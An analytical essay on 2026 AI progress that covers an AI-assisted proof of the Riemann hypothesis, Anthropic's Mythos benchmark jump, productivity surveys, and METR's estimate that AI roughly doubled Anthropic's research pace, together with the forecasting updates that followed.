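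On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full hypothesis. He found the proof with Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By his account, he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found in early December that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

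Such a count could mislead if AI were solving only the problems that suit it. Two estimates give no support to the suspicion that it mainly finds counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching widely, rather than proving general statements. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share in the October release at 21%. The estimates overlap, since both include problems from that release. The Riemann hypothesis is also a cleaner test than the others because people had named it in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky making this point and calling the hypothesis the obvious canary for dangerously advanced AI. How far the ability extends beyond work that a computer can check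 is a separate question.

### What the benchmarks could have shown

A forecaster in July 2025 could have tried to predict these results by extending a trend. OpenAI's Alexander Wei estimated that AI had gone from solving problems that take top humans six seconds to ones that take one minute, then ten minutes, and then about 100 minutes at the IMO. Even if that time had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown by a factor of about 22 over the next sixteen months, to roughly 36 hours. A problem that takes a working year of 2,000 hours is more than ten doublings away from 100 minutes, so the trend would have reached it in August 2028. Reaching it by November 2026 would have required a doubling about every seven weeks.

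Extrapolation therefore supported Litt. It went wrong partly because time horizons assume 50% success, whereas a proof has to be found only once. In OpenAI's October release, full solutions to 63% of 372 problems come to about 234, or 6% of the 4,000 attempted. A 6% success rate counts as failure on a chart of 50% horizons, but someone who tries 50 such problems, each with an independent 6% chance, has about a 95% chance of solving at least one. Attempts were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing per result, though the zeta result took far more.

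Working time may also be a poor guide to how hard a problem is for AI. A mathematician can spend years on a problem because the useful technique belongs to a field they don't know, while a language model has been trained on text from nearly every field. Roman Sauer, whose reaction also appears in Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". Even the 7/8 result came mostly from combining two existing methods. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that solving one needs a new type of mathematics or an unsuspected connection. If connecting known ideas is often enough to solve a hard problem, AI's broad training gives it an advantage that a chart of task lengths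 does not capture.

Ordinary mathematics benchmarks could not have settled the matter. Epoch AI's mathematics index had accelerated, but it measures performance on questions with known answers, and a model can improve on those without becoming able to do anything new. Epoch AI built a more suitable test from problems that nobody had solved. According to *FrontierMath*, the mathematicians who contributed the problems rated how notable a solution would be and guessed how long the person best placed to find it would need. By July 2026, *About FrontierMath* already treated the unit distance result as proof that AI could make highly significant contributions, and the benchmark's purpose was to find out how significant those contributions could be and how often AI could make them.

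A blank score in early 2026 would have been weak evidence that AI could not do research mathematics, because a test like this is slow to register the first successes. It had 50 problems by the end of July. A model with a 2% chance on each would have a 36% chance of solving none of them, while the same model run on 4,000 similar problems would solve about 80. Epoch AI also has a strict standard for crediting AI. Its *Open Problems* describes a solution that it declined to count because the authors could not clearly separate their own reasoning from the AI's. Alpöge's guidance might make even the Riemann proof a difficult case under that rule.

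### What forecasters could have known about Riemann

By February 2026, First Proof gave forecasters good reason to expect original results from AI within the year, and by May AI had produced some. There was less reason to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, an article by Joseph Howlett published in *Scientific American* on 12 August, reported that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem. Claude had not proved the hypothesis itself, and partial progress on a related problem often doesn't lead to a solution of the main one.

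In October, by contrast, there was reason to expect a full proof sooner. According to Leech and colleagues, the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving the 7/8 result without also getting the full hypothesis. Experts had thus regarded the two as nearly a single problem, and one of them had just been proved. Yet on Metaculus, the expected date of a proof, which had been in the 2040s in July, was still around 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. But if the chance of a proof is the same every year, a median nine years away implies about a 7% chance in the next year and less than 1% in the next six weeks, which was too low after Calegari's remark.

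Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters did better, giving a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. A draft proof of more than 900 pages was another sign that the hypothesis was closer to being proved than it looked. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had been sharing it with other mathematicians for months. If it holds up, people could also have solved the problem without AI.

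Litt's statement of July 2025 was sound, because he said only that a proof was not clearly on the horizon, and on the evidence of one easy contest it wasn't. People who took him to mean that it was decades away added a claim he hadn't made. Even those who reasoned well had to change their minds afterwards, because an event they considered very unlikely had happened. Suppose someone in July 2025 gave a 5% chance to the idea that famous problems would start to fall soon after models could write reliable proofs. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by November 2026 was 5% likely under that idea and only 0.1% likely otherwise, the proof should raise their confidence in the idea from 5% to about 72%.

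Traders did change their minds in November about the next great target, P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. Within a week of the proof, the market price for someone settling it before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50%. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, although he also thought 5% had been too low. He objected more firmly to how the odds were spread across dates. The market gave a 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days, yet its odds for 2029 and later were too low to be consistent with its nearer ones. If the daily chance were constant and the cumulative chance reached 50% by the end of 2027, the chance of an answer in those first 37 days would be only about 6%.

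## Claude Mythos: one result above the trend and a claim of fourfold productivity

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published its system card, a report on how the company tested the model. One chart in the card seemed to show about six months of progress in three. Anthropic also reported that technical staff felt roughly four times as productive with the model as they would have been without AI. The chart result depended on a single data point and the productivity figure came from a survey, so together they were only a tentative sign that a feedback loop had begun in which AI speeds up AI research.

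### The new point on the chart

The chart used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic fitted it to about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few benchmarks link Anthropic's results to Epoch AI's public data, so AECI and public ECI scores are not directly comparable.

To check whether the pace of progress had changed, Anthropic fitted two lines to its record-setting models, much as Epoch AI had done for the 2024 acceleration, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the data split at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

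The ratio depends heavily on where the split falls. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a little under three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview followed two months later. Todd read the chart as showing six months of progress in those two months, or in three counting the wait for a full release. Using the two-month figure, a split at Opus 4.6 gives a ratio of 3. A split at Opus 4.5 includes the same jump but measures nine months of progress over five months, which lowers the ratio to 1.8.

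The score was also uncertain, because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview and few could measure its ability precisely. In a later system card, Anthropic put the old slope at about 13.6 AECI points a year, so three extra months of progress would be worth 3.4 points. The 95% interval for the model's score extended 2.7 points below the estimate. The choice of benchmarks alone was therefore unlikely to explain the whole jump, but it could explain much of it.

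*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* nevertheless extrapolated from the jump to a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6. By November, when successors to Mythos Preview were on sale, METR estimated a time horizon of 27 hours for the best public models on its new tasks.

### What each explanation predicted

Anthropic accepted that the upward trend in its record had steepened but argued that AI had not caused this. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that they had worked without much help from the models of the time. These interviews were its most direct evidence but also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the details were commercially sensitive. In the first weeks of internal use, staff had also claimed several times that Mythos had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up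 these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

Anthropic also argued, less convincingly, that even if AI had caused the bend, the speedup would have come from the earlier models that helped to build Mythos Preview. Greenblatt replied that this supports the opposite conclusion, because if weaker AIs had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

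Todd thought the jump was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Larger models generally perform better, so a company that trains one ahead of the usual schedule brings forward progress that would have come later. The size was a guess, though, and Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had typically been too high.

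These explanations differ in what they predict for later models, both those of the Mythos class and the cheaper Opus class.

| Explanation of the jump | Next Mythos model | Next Opus models |
|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up research, and the gains compound | Further above the old line | Rising above the line too |
| Mythos is an unusually large model | About as far above the line as before | Still on the line |
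| Human researchers made a one-off advance | About as far above the line as before | Above the line once they use the advance |
| Fluke | Back towards the line | On the line |

Todd had suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. That test would not separate most of the explanations, because three of the four in the table predict that the next Mythos model will be above the old trend line. A better test was whether the gap between new models and that line would grow.

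### The models that followed

Opus 4.7 came out soon after Mythos Preview and scored about one point above the earlier trend line, within the normal error. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took this as further evidence that Mythos's lead came from its size. The result was also evidence against a general acceleration, but only weak evidence, because Mythos had had little time to contribute to Opus 4.7.

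Mythos 5 provided a better test in June. Anthropic gave it an AECI of 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. It was about as far above the earlier trend line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic concluded that progress had returned to its earlier rate from a higher level, which did not fit an acceleration with compounding gains.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it seems. Two months should add about 2.3 points at the old pace and 4.5 at double that pace. The measured gain was 2.4, but the interval for Mythos 5 ran from 157.3 to 165.4, which includes the scores predicted by both paces. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gain has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and the result favours the old pace by a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. Someone who gave a lasting doubling of the pace a 30% chance should have lowered that to about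 24%. The two scores share many benchmarks, so some of the errors probably cancel, which would strengthen the evidence, but even a ratio of 2 would lower the 30% only to 18%.

Wiblin's assessment of the result in July was about right. He thought it counted against a permanent speed-up, especially because Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos heavily in their research during those two months. He preferred to explain the earlier jump by Mythos's very large size, and expected similar jumps every year or two as companies got enough chips to train a model larger than any before it. But he added that two points two months apart were not enough to settle the matter, and that nobody should be shocked if the next release showed progress speeding up again.

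The next release, Opus 5, scored 162.1 in July, level with Mythos 5, and was the first Opus model above the old trend line. Anthropic saw no further change of slope but called the evidence "not conclusive". If Opus 5 was much smaller than Mythos 5, size alone cannot explain their equal scores, and either the advances behind Mythos had spread to other models or Anthropic had found new ones.

Mythos 5.1 then scored 162.0. Counting only released models, the AECI had hardly changed since June. But Anthropic had also tested two models that it did not plan to release, and it mentioned early signs of a possible acceleration in its August risk report. Released models had become a poor guide to the company's internal pace. In November, METR found that this pace was about twice that of a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported.

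Gary Marcus thought people were overreacting to Mythos for different reasons. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he responded to alarm over METR's time horizon chart, which by then reached 16 hours. He objected that the chart covers only software tasks and requires only 50% success, whereas the main weakness of such models is unreliability. He also credited much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking, which competes with the explanation that Mythos was larger. Opus 4.7 is a problem for Marcus's explanation, because it could use the same kinds of tools and still landed on the old trend line.

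Marcus was right that a 16-hour horizon does not make a model a dependable worker. But METR applied the same 50% standard to every earlier model, so the standard cannot explain why one model was above the trend. Marcus also argued that Mythos was close to the trend on the ECI, which covers more kinds of ability. He relied on a chart by Ramez Naam, but a reader of Todd's post noted that Naam had made it by converting Anthropic's own AECI scores, so it showed the same evidence on a different scale. Mythos could be well above Anthropic's trend and close to the industry's if Anthropic had been behind its rivals and caught up, which Todd thought possible. Similarly, Epoch AI reports that sceptics of the model's hacking abilities say OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks.

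### The fourfold claim

According to the system card, technical staff reported an average productivity gain "on the order of 4×" compared with using no AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March poll of 130 research staff in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The median answer for Opus 4.6 in February was twofold, according to Todd.

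In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt defined the claimed speedup as "serial labor acceleration". For the claim to hold, Anthropic would have to find its AI as valuable as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI assistance, in meetings and thinking as well as coding.

If he came to believe that, he would tentatively cut his median for an automated coder from four years away to 1.3, and his median for AI that matches people at AI research from five years away to 2.5. Most of the change would come from learning that AI was already much closer to these milestones than he had thought, and only a little from expecting faster progress afterwards.

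But he thought it very unlikely. His own rough estimate was 1.55-fold, and he believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey, including what it asked or how long people spent answering. Outsiders could not use the model, so the survey was nearly the only direct public evidence of how much the model was speeding up research.

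The wording of such a question matters a great deal. An employee might answer how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, but some of that work was done only because AI made it easy. Kwa (2026), giving his own view and not METR's, describes colleagues at METR using AI to generate a tool they would never have written by hand, which visualises the dependencies between a project's tasks. AI may have made building it 20 times faster, but METR did not gain 20 times as much value.

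A forecaster can still update a little on the survey. Suppose they give a true fourfold acceleration a 5% chance, and think staff would report a figure near four with 60% probability if it were true and 20% probability if the real gain were much smaller. The 20% allows for a vague question and respondents who were keen users. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises the 5% to about 14%. That is enough to take the possibility seriously and to make a better survey well worth having, but not enough to adopt the timeline that Greenblatt attached to the claim.

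### From faster coding to faster progress

Even a true fourfold gain in labour would not make AI progress four times as fast. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and some progress comes from training larger models. Greenblatt combined these in two steps:

research speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45

overall progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

L is the serial labor acceleration and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. The second line reflects his view that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and a third from larger training runs. If L is 4 and C stays at 1, research runs about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. If L is 1.55, his own estimate, overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, another of Greenblatt's posts, gives a similar result, in which making engineering 1.6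 times as fast makes progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt considered anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for labour. Over that range, a fourfold acceleration makes progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic estimated an even smaller effect. It said that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold, compared with 5.3-fold under Greenblatt's formula. To fit Anthropic's figure, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, which would make computing power by far the more important input. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic either had an unpublished model very different from his or did not mean its survey figure literally.

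The same formula gives a strong reason to doubt that AI caused the April jump. Researchers built Mythos Preview with help from Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Those models would have had to make staff 5.3 times as productive to double the pace of progress, and about 12 times as productive to triple it. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 only doubled their productivity, which would raise the pace to about 1.3 times what it had been. Even taken at face value, the survey therefore leaves most of the jump unexplained. Todd used a similar calculation to reject the feedback-loop explanation before Mythos 5 came out.

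Anthropic also measured productivity by the amount of code merged. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. The company said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Kwa calculated what the increase would imply if the new code were as good as the old. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and were no more productive in the rest of their work. Under a standard economic model, their total output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

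This estimate hardly changes with how much researchers need their other work to keep up with their coding. If every piece of code required a fixed amount of thinking and planning, even instant coding could at most double both total output and code output, because it would free only the half of the week spent on code. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so Kwa ruled out a bottleneck that strict. But that inference assumes that people write extra code only when it is useful, and he granted that some of it may be padding or written for fun. AI also tends to write longer code. If AI-written code were 1.83 times as long for the same function, his more detailed model would give a gain of about twofold. He settled on about 2.5-fold, well above Greenblatt's figure from the spring but well below fourfold.

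Wiblin was more sceptical about how much any such gain matters. Coding becomes a smaller part of the job as AI takes it over, and he doubted that unlimited free code would necessarily double the speed of research. A researcher told him that shared code libraries and other tools have cut some tasks from a year, during a doctorate a decade ago, to an afternoon. Yet the field's rate of progress had stayed roughly constant, because the remaining problems had become harder. Anthropic's research staff had likewise grown from tens to thousands without a comparable rise in speed.

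### How far to trust people's own estimates

The best-known evidence on self-reported productivity comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. METR took tasks that open-source developers needed to do and randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI tools. Without random assignment, developers would have used AI on the tasks that suit it, and the comparison would have mixed up the effect of the tools with the choice of tasks.

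According to Kwa, AI slowed the developers down by about 20% on average, but they believed it had sped them up by about 20%. A task that would have taken ten hours without AI took about twelve with it, and felt like it had taken about eight. The developers also wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI, so counting lines would also have wrongly suggested a speedup.

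That trial tested models from the era of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it no longer measures what AI can do. It still shows that experienced people can misjudge even the direction of the effect, but it is a poor guide to the size of the error at Anthropic. The developers' belief was off by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing a reported fourfold gain by 1.5 still leaves a gain of about 2.7 times. Kwa also attributes part of the mistake to inexperience with AI, which hardly applies to Anthropic's staff. Greenblatt's much lower estimate must therefore rest mainly on his doubts about the survey question.

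METR tried to repeat the trial with newer models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that these models speed developers up materially, but that the method had stopped working. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they might have had to do them without it. The remaining tasks were those where AI helped least, so the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggested. Many developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

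METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared that with the time the staff spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. They probably overstate the gain across a whole job because they cover only work that people chose to give to the AI, including work they might otherwise have skipped. METR also surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who estimated their own gain at around twofold.

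## METR's inside look at Anthropic in autumn 2026

In April 2026, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, asked for a third party to interview or survey Anthropic's staff about how much AI was helping them. METR held such interviews in the autumn and examined the company's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) puts Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier pace. Public data had barely shown a change. Over the next two weeks, several well-known forecasters brought forward their dates for fully automated AI research, although Anthropic had withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

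### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in roughly the combined hours of two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and training compute. METR called the access "unprecedented", but Lorica notes that it could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, so it depended on the company for much of its data.

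METR took no payment. Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

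Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but not most of the evidence it had found most useful in reaching them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

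METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. It covers the August report, in which Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa explains that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In August, an outsider who took the public wording literally could have imagined anything from a slight speed-up to a near doubling.

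### A pace about twice the old one

METR's published estimate is based on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of model ability. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's plainer summary that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. METR's overall judgement allows a wider range than the confidence interval. It would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and its staff disagreed to some extent.

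The estimate of 1.9 calls for caution because its confidence interval only accounts for scatter in the scores under one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave central estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests this is lower than 1.9 either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

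The index also covers only well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and many of its benchmarks have become too easy for the newest models. METR is uncertain how the index relates to broader ability in the real world.

Even with inside access, METR published about a year after the pace appears to have changed. In the earlier worked example, a change from seven-month to four-month doublings took 13 months to reach an even chance of detection, so no one could have expected measurements much earlier to settle whether the pace had changed.

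### Why the internal models changed the picture

Among the released models covered in the previous section, the AECI rose from 158.9 for Mythos Preview in April to about 162 for Opus 5 in July. That gain of about 3.1 points is close to the 3.4 points expected over three months at the old pace of about 13.6 points a year. A forecaster who saw only these models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once with Mythos and then returned to its former rate.

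METR's public time horizons gave no clearer sign that the pace of progress had doubled. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 110 days, which falls between METR's two estimates from January. The tasks had changed in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but nobody could have inferred a doubling of the pace from it.

Internal models helped because they extended the record beyond the released models, which ended too early to distinguish a single jump followed by the old slope from a steeper trend. The recent AECI trend in METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year. If Anthropic tested a model two months after Mythos Preview, the jump would predict a score about 2.6 points lower than the steeper trend would. The error in comparing two such scores is about 2.7 points, so the test would hardly separate the two explanations. After six months, the predictions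 are about 166 for the jump and 173 for the steeper trend, a gap nearly three times the error. Once METR added the later internal models, a jump alone no longer fitted the data.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the scores quite well. The difference between a jump and a steeper slope matters for forecasts because a company may repeat a jump only rarely, while a steeper slope adds to the gains every month.

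Two of the internal points share dates with public models, and dprkay took them to be other versions of the same underlying models. The scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. If dprkay is right, each pair should count as little more than one observation.

Mixing released and internal models can also make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose an analyst dates the older models by their public release and the newest one by its internal completion, three months before it would normally have been released. Fifteen months of ordinary progress would then appear to take twelve, making an unchanged pace look 1.25 times as fast. This kind of error could explain some of an apparent 1.9-fold acceleration, but not most of it.

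### How much of it came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. At 1.9 times the old pace, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI by itself would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other causes probably contributed when the pace first rose in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Its staff understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

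Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons behind the 80% guess were redacted. She works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. Outsiders have therefore had to test the guess indirectly.

One rival explanation is that Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued this after METR's report, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread. The 2024 acceleration in the ECI came mostly from OpenAI's models, which set the industry's records at the time. Each company's slope roughly doubled once, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025, and that change is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal models. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough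 then, so nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit them with Anthropic's.

This explanation fits METR's view that other causes helped to start the change. It may also explain why the figure falls to 1.4 with all developers included, because OpenAI's earlier acceleration had already raised the industry's pace before October 2025. But it requires assuming that Anthropic scaled up this kind of training long after February 2025, when it began selling Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that could reason at length. A new training method should raise the slope once, while growing help from AI should keep steepening it. A straight line fitted to one year of scores cannot distinguish the two.

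Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew less comfortable with it. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training but not for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a sensible company would give them more computing power for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, doubling that computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI. For progress to be 1.9 times as fast, researchers would have to be about 4.7 times as productive if computing power for experiments stayed on trend, but only about 2.7 times if it doubled.

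A week later, Tadepalli (2026) estimated in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share falls below 50% if Anthropic increased this computing power in proportion to the help from AI. Labour has an exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula, so if both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that to METR's 80% gives 44%.

His case rests on Anthropic's incentives, and he has no figures for what the company did. Anthropic may have wanted more chips for experiments without having them, since chips that run experiments cannot serve customers or train the next model at the same time. It is also unclear what "due to AI" should mean. If Anthropic ran the extra experiments only because AI had made them worth running, one could fairly credit AI with part of their effect, since they would not have happened without it. The distinction between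 computing power and AI labour still matters to a forecaster, because money and chip supply limit how fast a company can add computing power, whereas each better model can add more AI labour.

The table shows how much AI speeds up progress under several combinations of METR's figures and the lower share that Tadepalli's argument implies.

| Overall pace compared with before | AI's share 80% | AI's share 45% |
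|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 2.5 | 1.9 |

A forecaster can also ask whether researchers are plausibly productive enough to produce such an effect. Cotra estimated how much more productive AI would have to make researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Because part of that progress comes from larger training runs, algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments contribute about equally to those improvements, the gain in labour has to be the square of that figure, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so the gain must keep growing to hold the new pace. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra very tentatively estimates that the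 gain would have to be tenfold, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one day.

Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about twelvefold in October, which seems to support her. But the figure comes from informal Slack polls that people answered with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR had asked for a larger sample, a better framing and more finely graded answers after reviewing a more formal Anthropic survey in May, and the emoji polls were hardly an improvement on that survey.

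Tadepalli considers even a sevenfold gain implausible. By his calculation, a gain that large would mean Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, or 98% of its researchers, than lose its AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. He reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. From those answers he calculates a labour gain of about 1.3-fold, which would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast.

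The figure of 1.3 understates the full productivity gain from AI, because it compares against researchers who already had GPT-5.2. If that model alone made them 1.5 times as productive, the full gain would be about twofold. That would still speed up progress only about 1.3-fold, well short of 1.7, so OpenAI's survey is real evidence against METR's attribution unless AI helps far more at Anthropic. The thought experiment about losing 91% of the computing power is less persuasive. Greenblatt's exponents are guesses, and nobody knows how research would go with a tenth of the usual computing power, so the absurd result may come from a flaw in the formula.

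### What forecasters had expected

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR had at least recognised the possibility, criticising Anthropic in a May review for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The AI Futures Project had published new forecasts less than three months earlier. In the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

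In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) is surprised that people were surprised by METR's report from inside Anthropic. He asks what they had expected it to conclude, and tells them they should have made many of these updates months ago. People inside the companies had already been saying publicly that progress was speeding up, and he saw no reason to wait for METR to repeat it.

Readers had a good deal of public material to update on. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Late that month, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, and a card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models gave about 1.7. Anyone who believed the Haiku card needed only a small update to reach 1.9.

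His question is the right one under the rule that expected updates must balance. Someone who thought METR would probably confirm the company's figures should have made most of their update before it did. Suppose a forecaster gave a sharp, AI-driven speed-up a 30% chance in the summer, and thought Anthropic was twice as likely to publish such figures if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. By October, the forecaster's estimate should have been about 46%. If METR was then four times as likely to report a doubling when there was one as when there wasn't, its assessment should have raised the estimate to about 77%. In this example, about a third of the total increase should have come before November.

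He goes too far in treating a major update in November as a sign of an earlier mistake. The insiders' statements were mixed, since Anthropic had publicly reported in August that the factor was still below two. A company preparing to sell shares also has reasons to make its technology look powerful. METR had less at stake in the answer, had seen the private figures, and offered a judgement about AI's share that could not be drawn from the earlier numbers.

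### How far to move

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast the most. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts when AI will become a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo's median had been the end of 2028. In November, all the contributors thought this would likely happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

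They used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software research gains per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
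| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold effect of AI | February 2027 |

The earliest date is also the least secure. Even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of the original model's runs had produced an effect that large by November, so the filtered forecast comes from a small set of unusual runs. When the group also required a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026, the dates moved later. Because the model assigned such a low probability to what METR reported, its structure may be wrong as well as its settings. The group looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusions.

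The straight-line methods are more robust because they do not depend on the feedback from AI growing, but they still depend on the recent pace being real and continuing. They are also not independent, since they draw on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace or on Anthropic's own figures. If AI's effect is closer to 1.3, as the all-developer estimate implies, events were barely outside Greenblatt's expected range and there is much less to explain.

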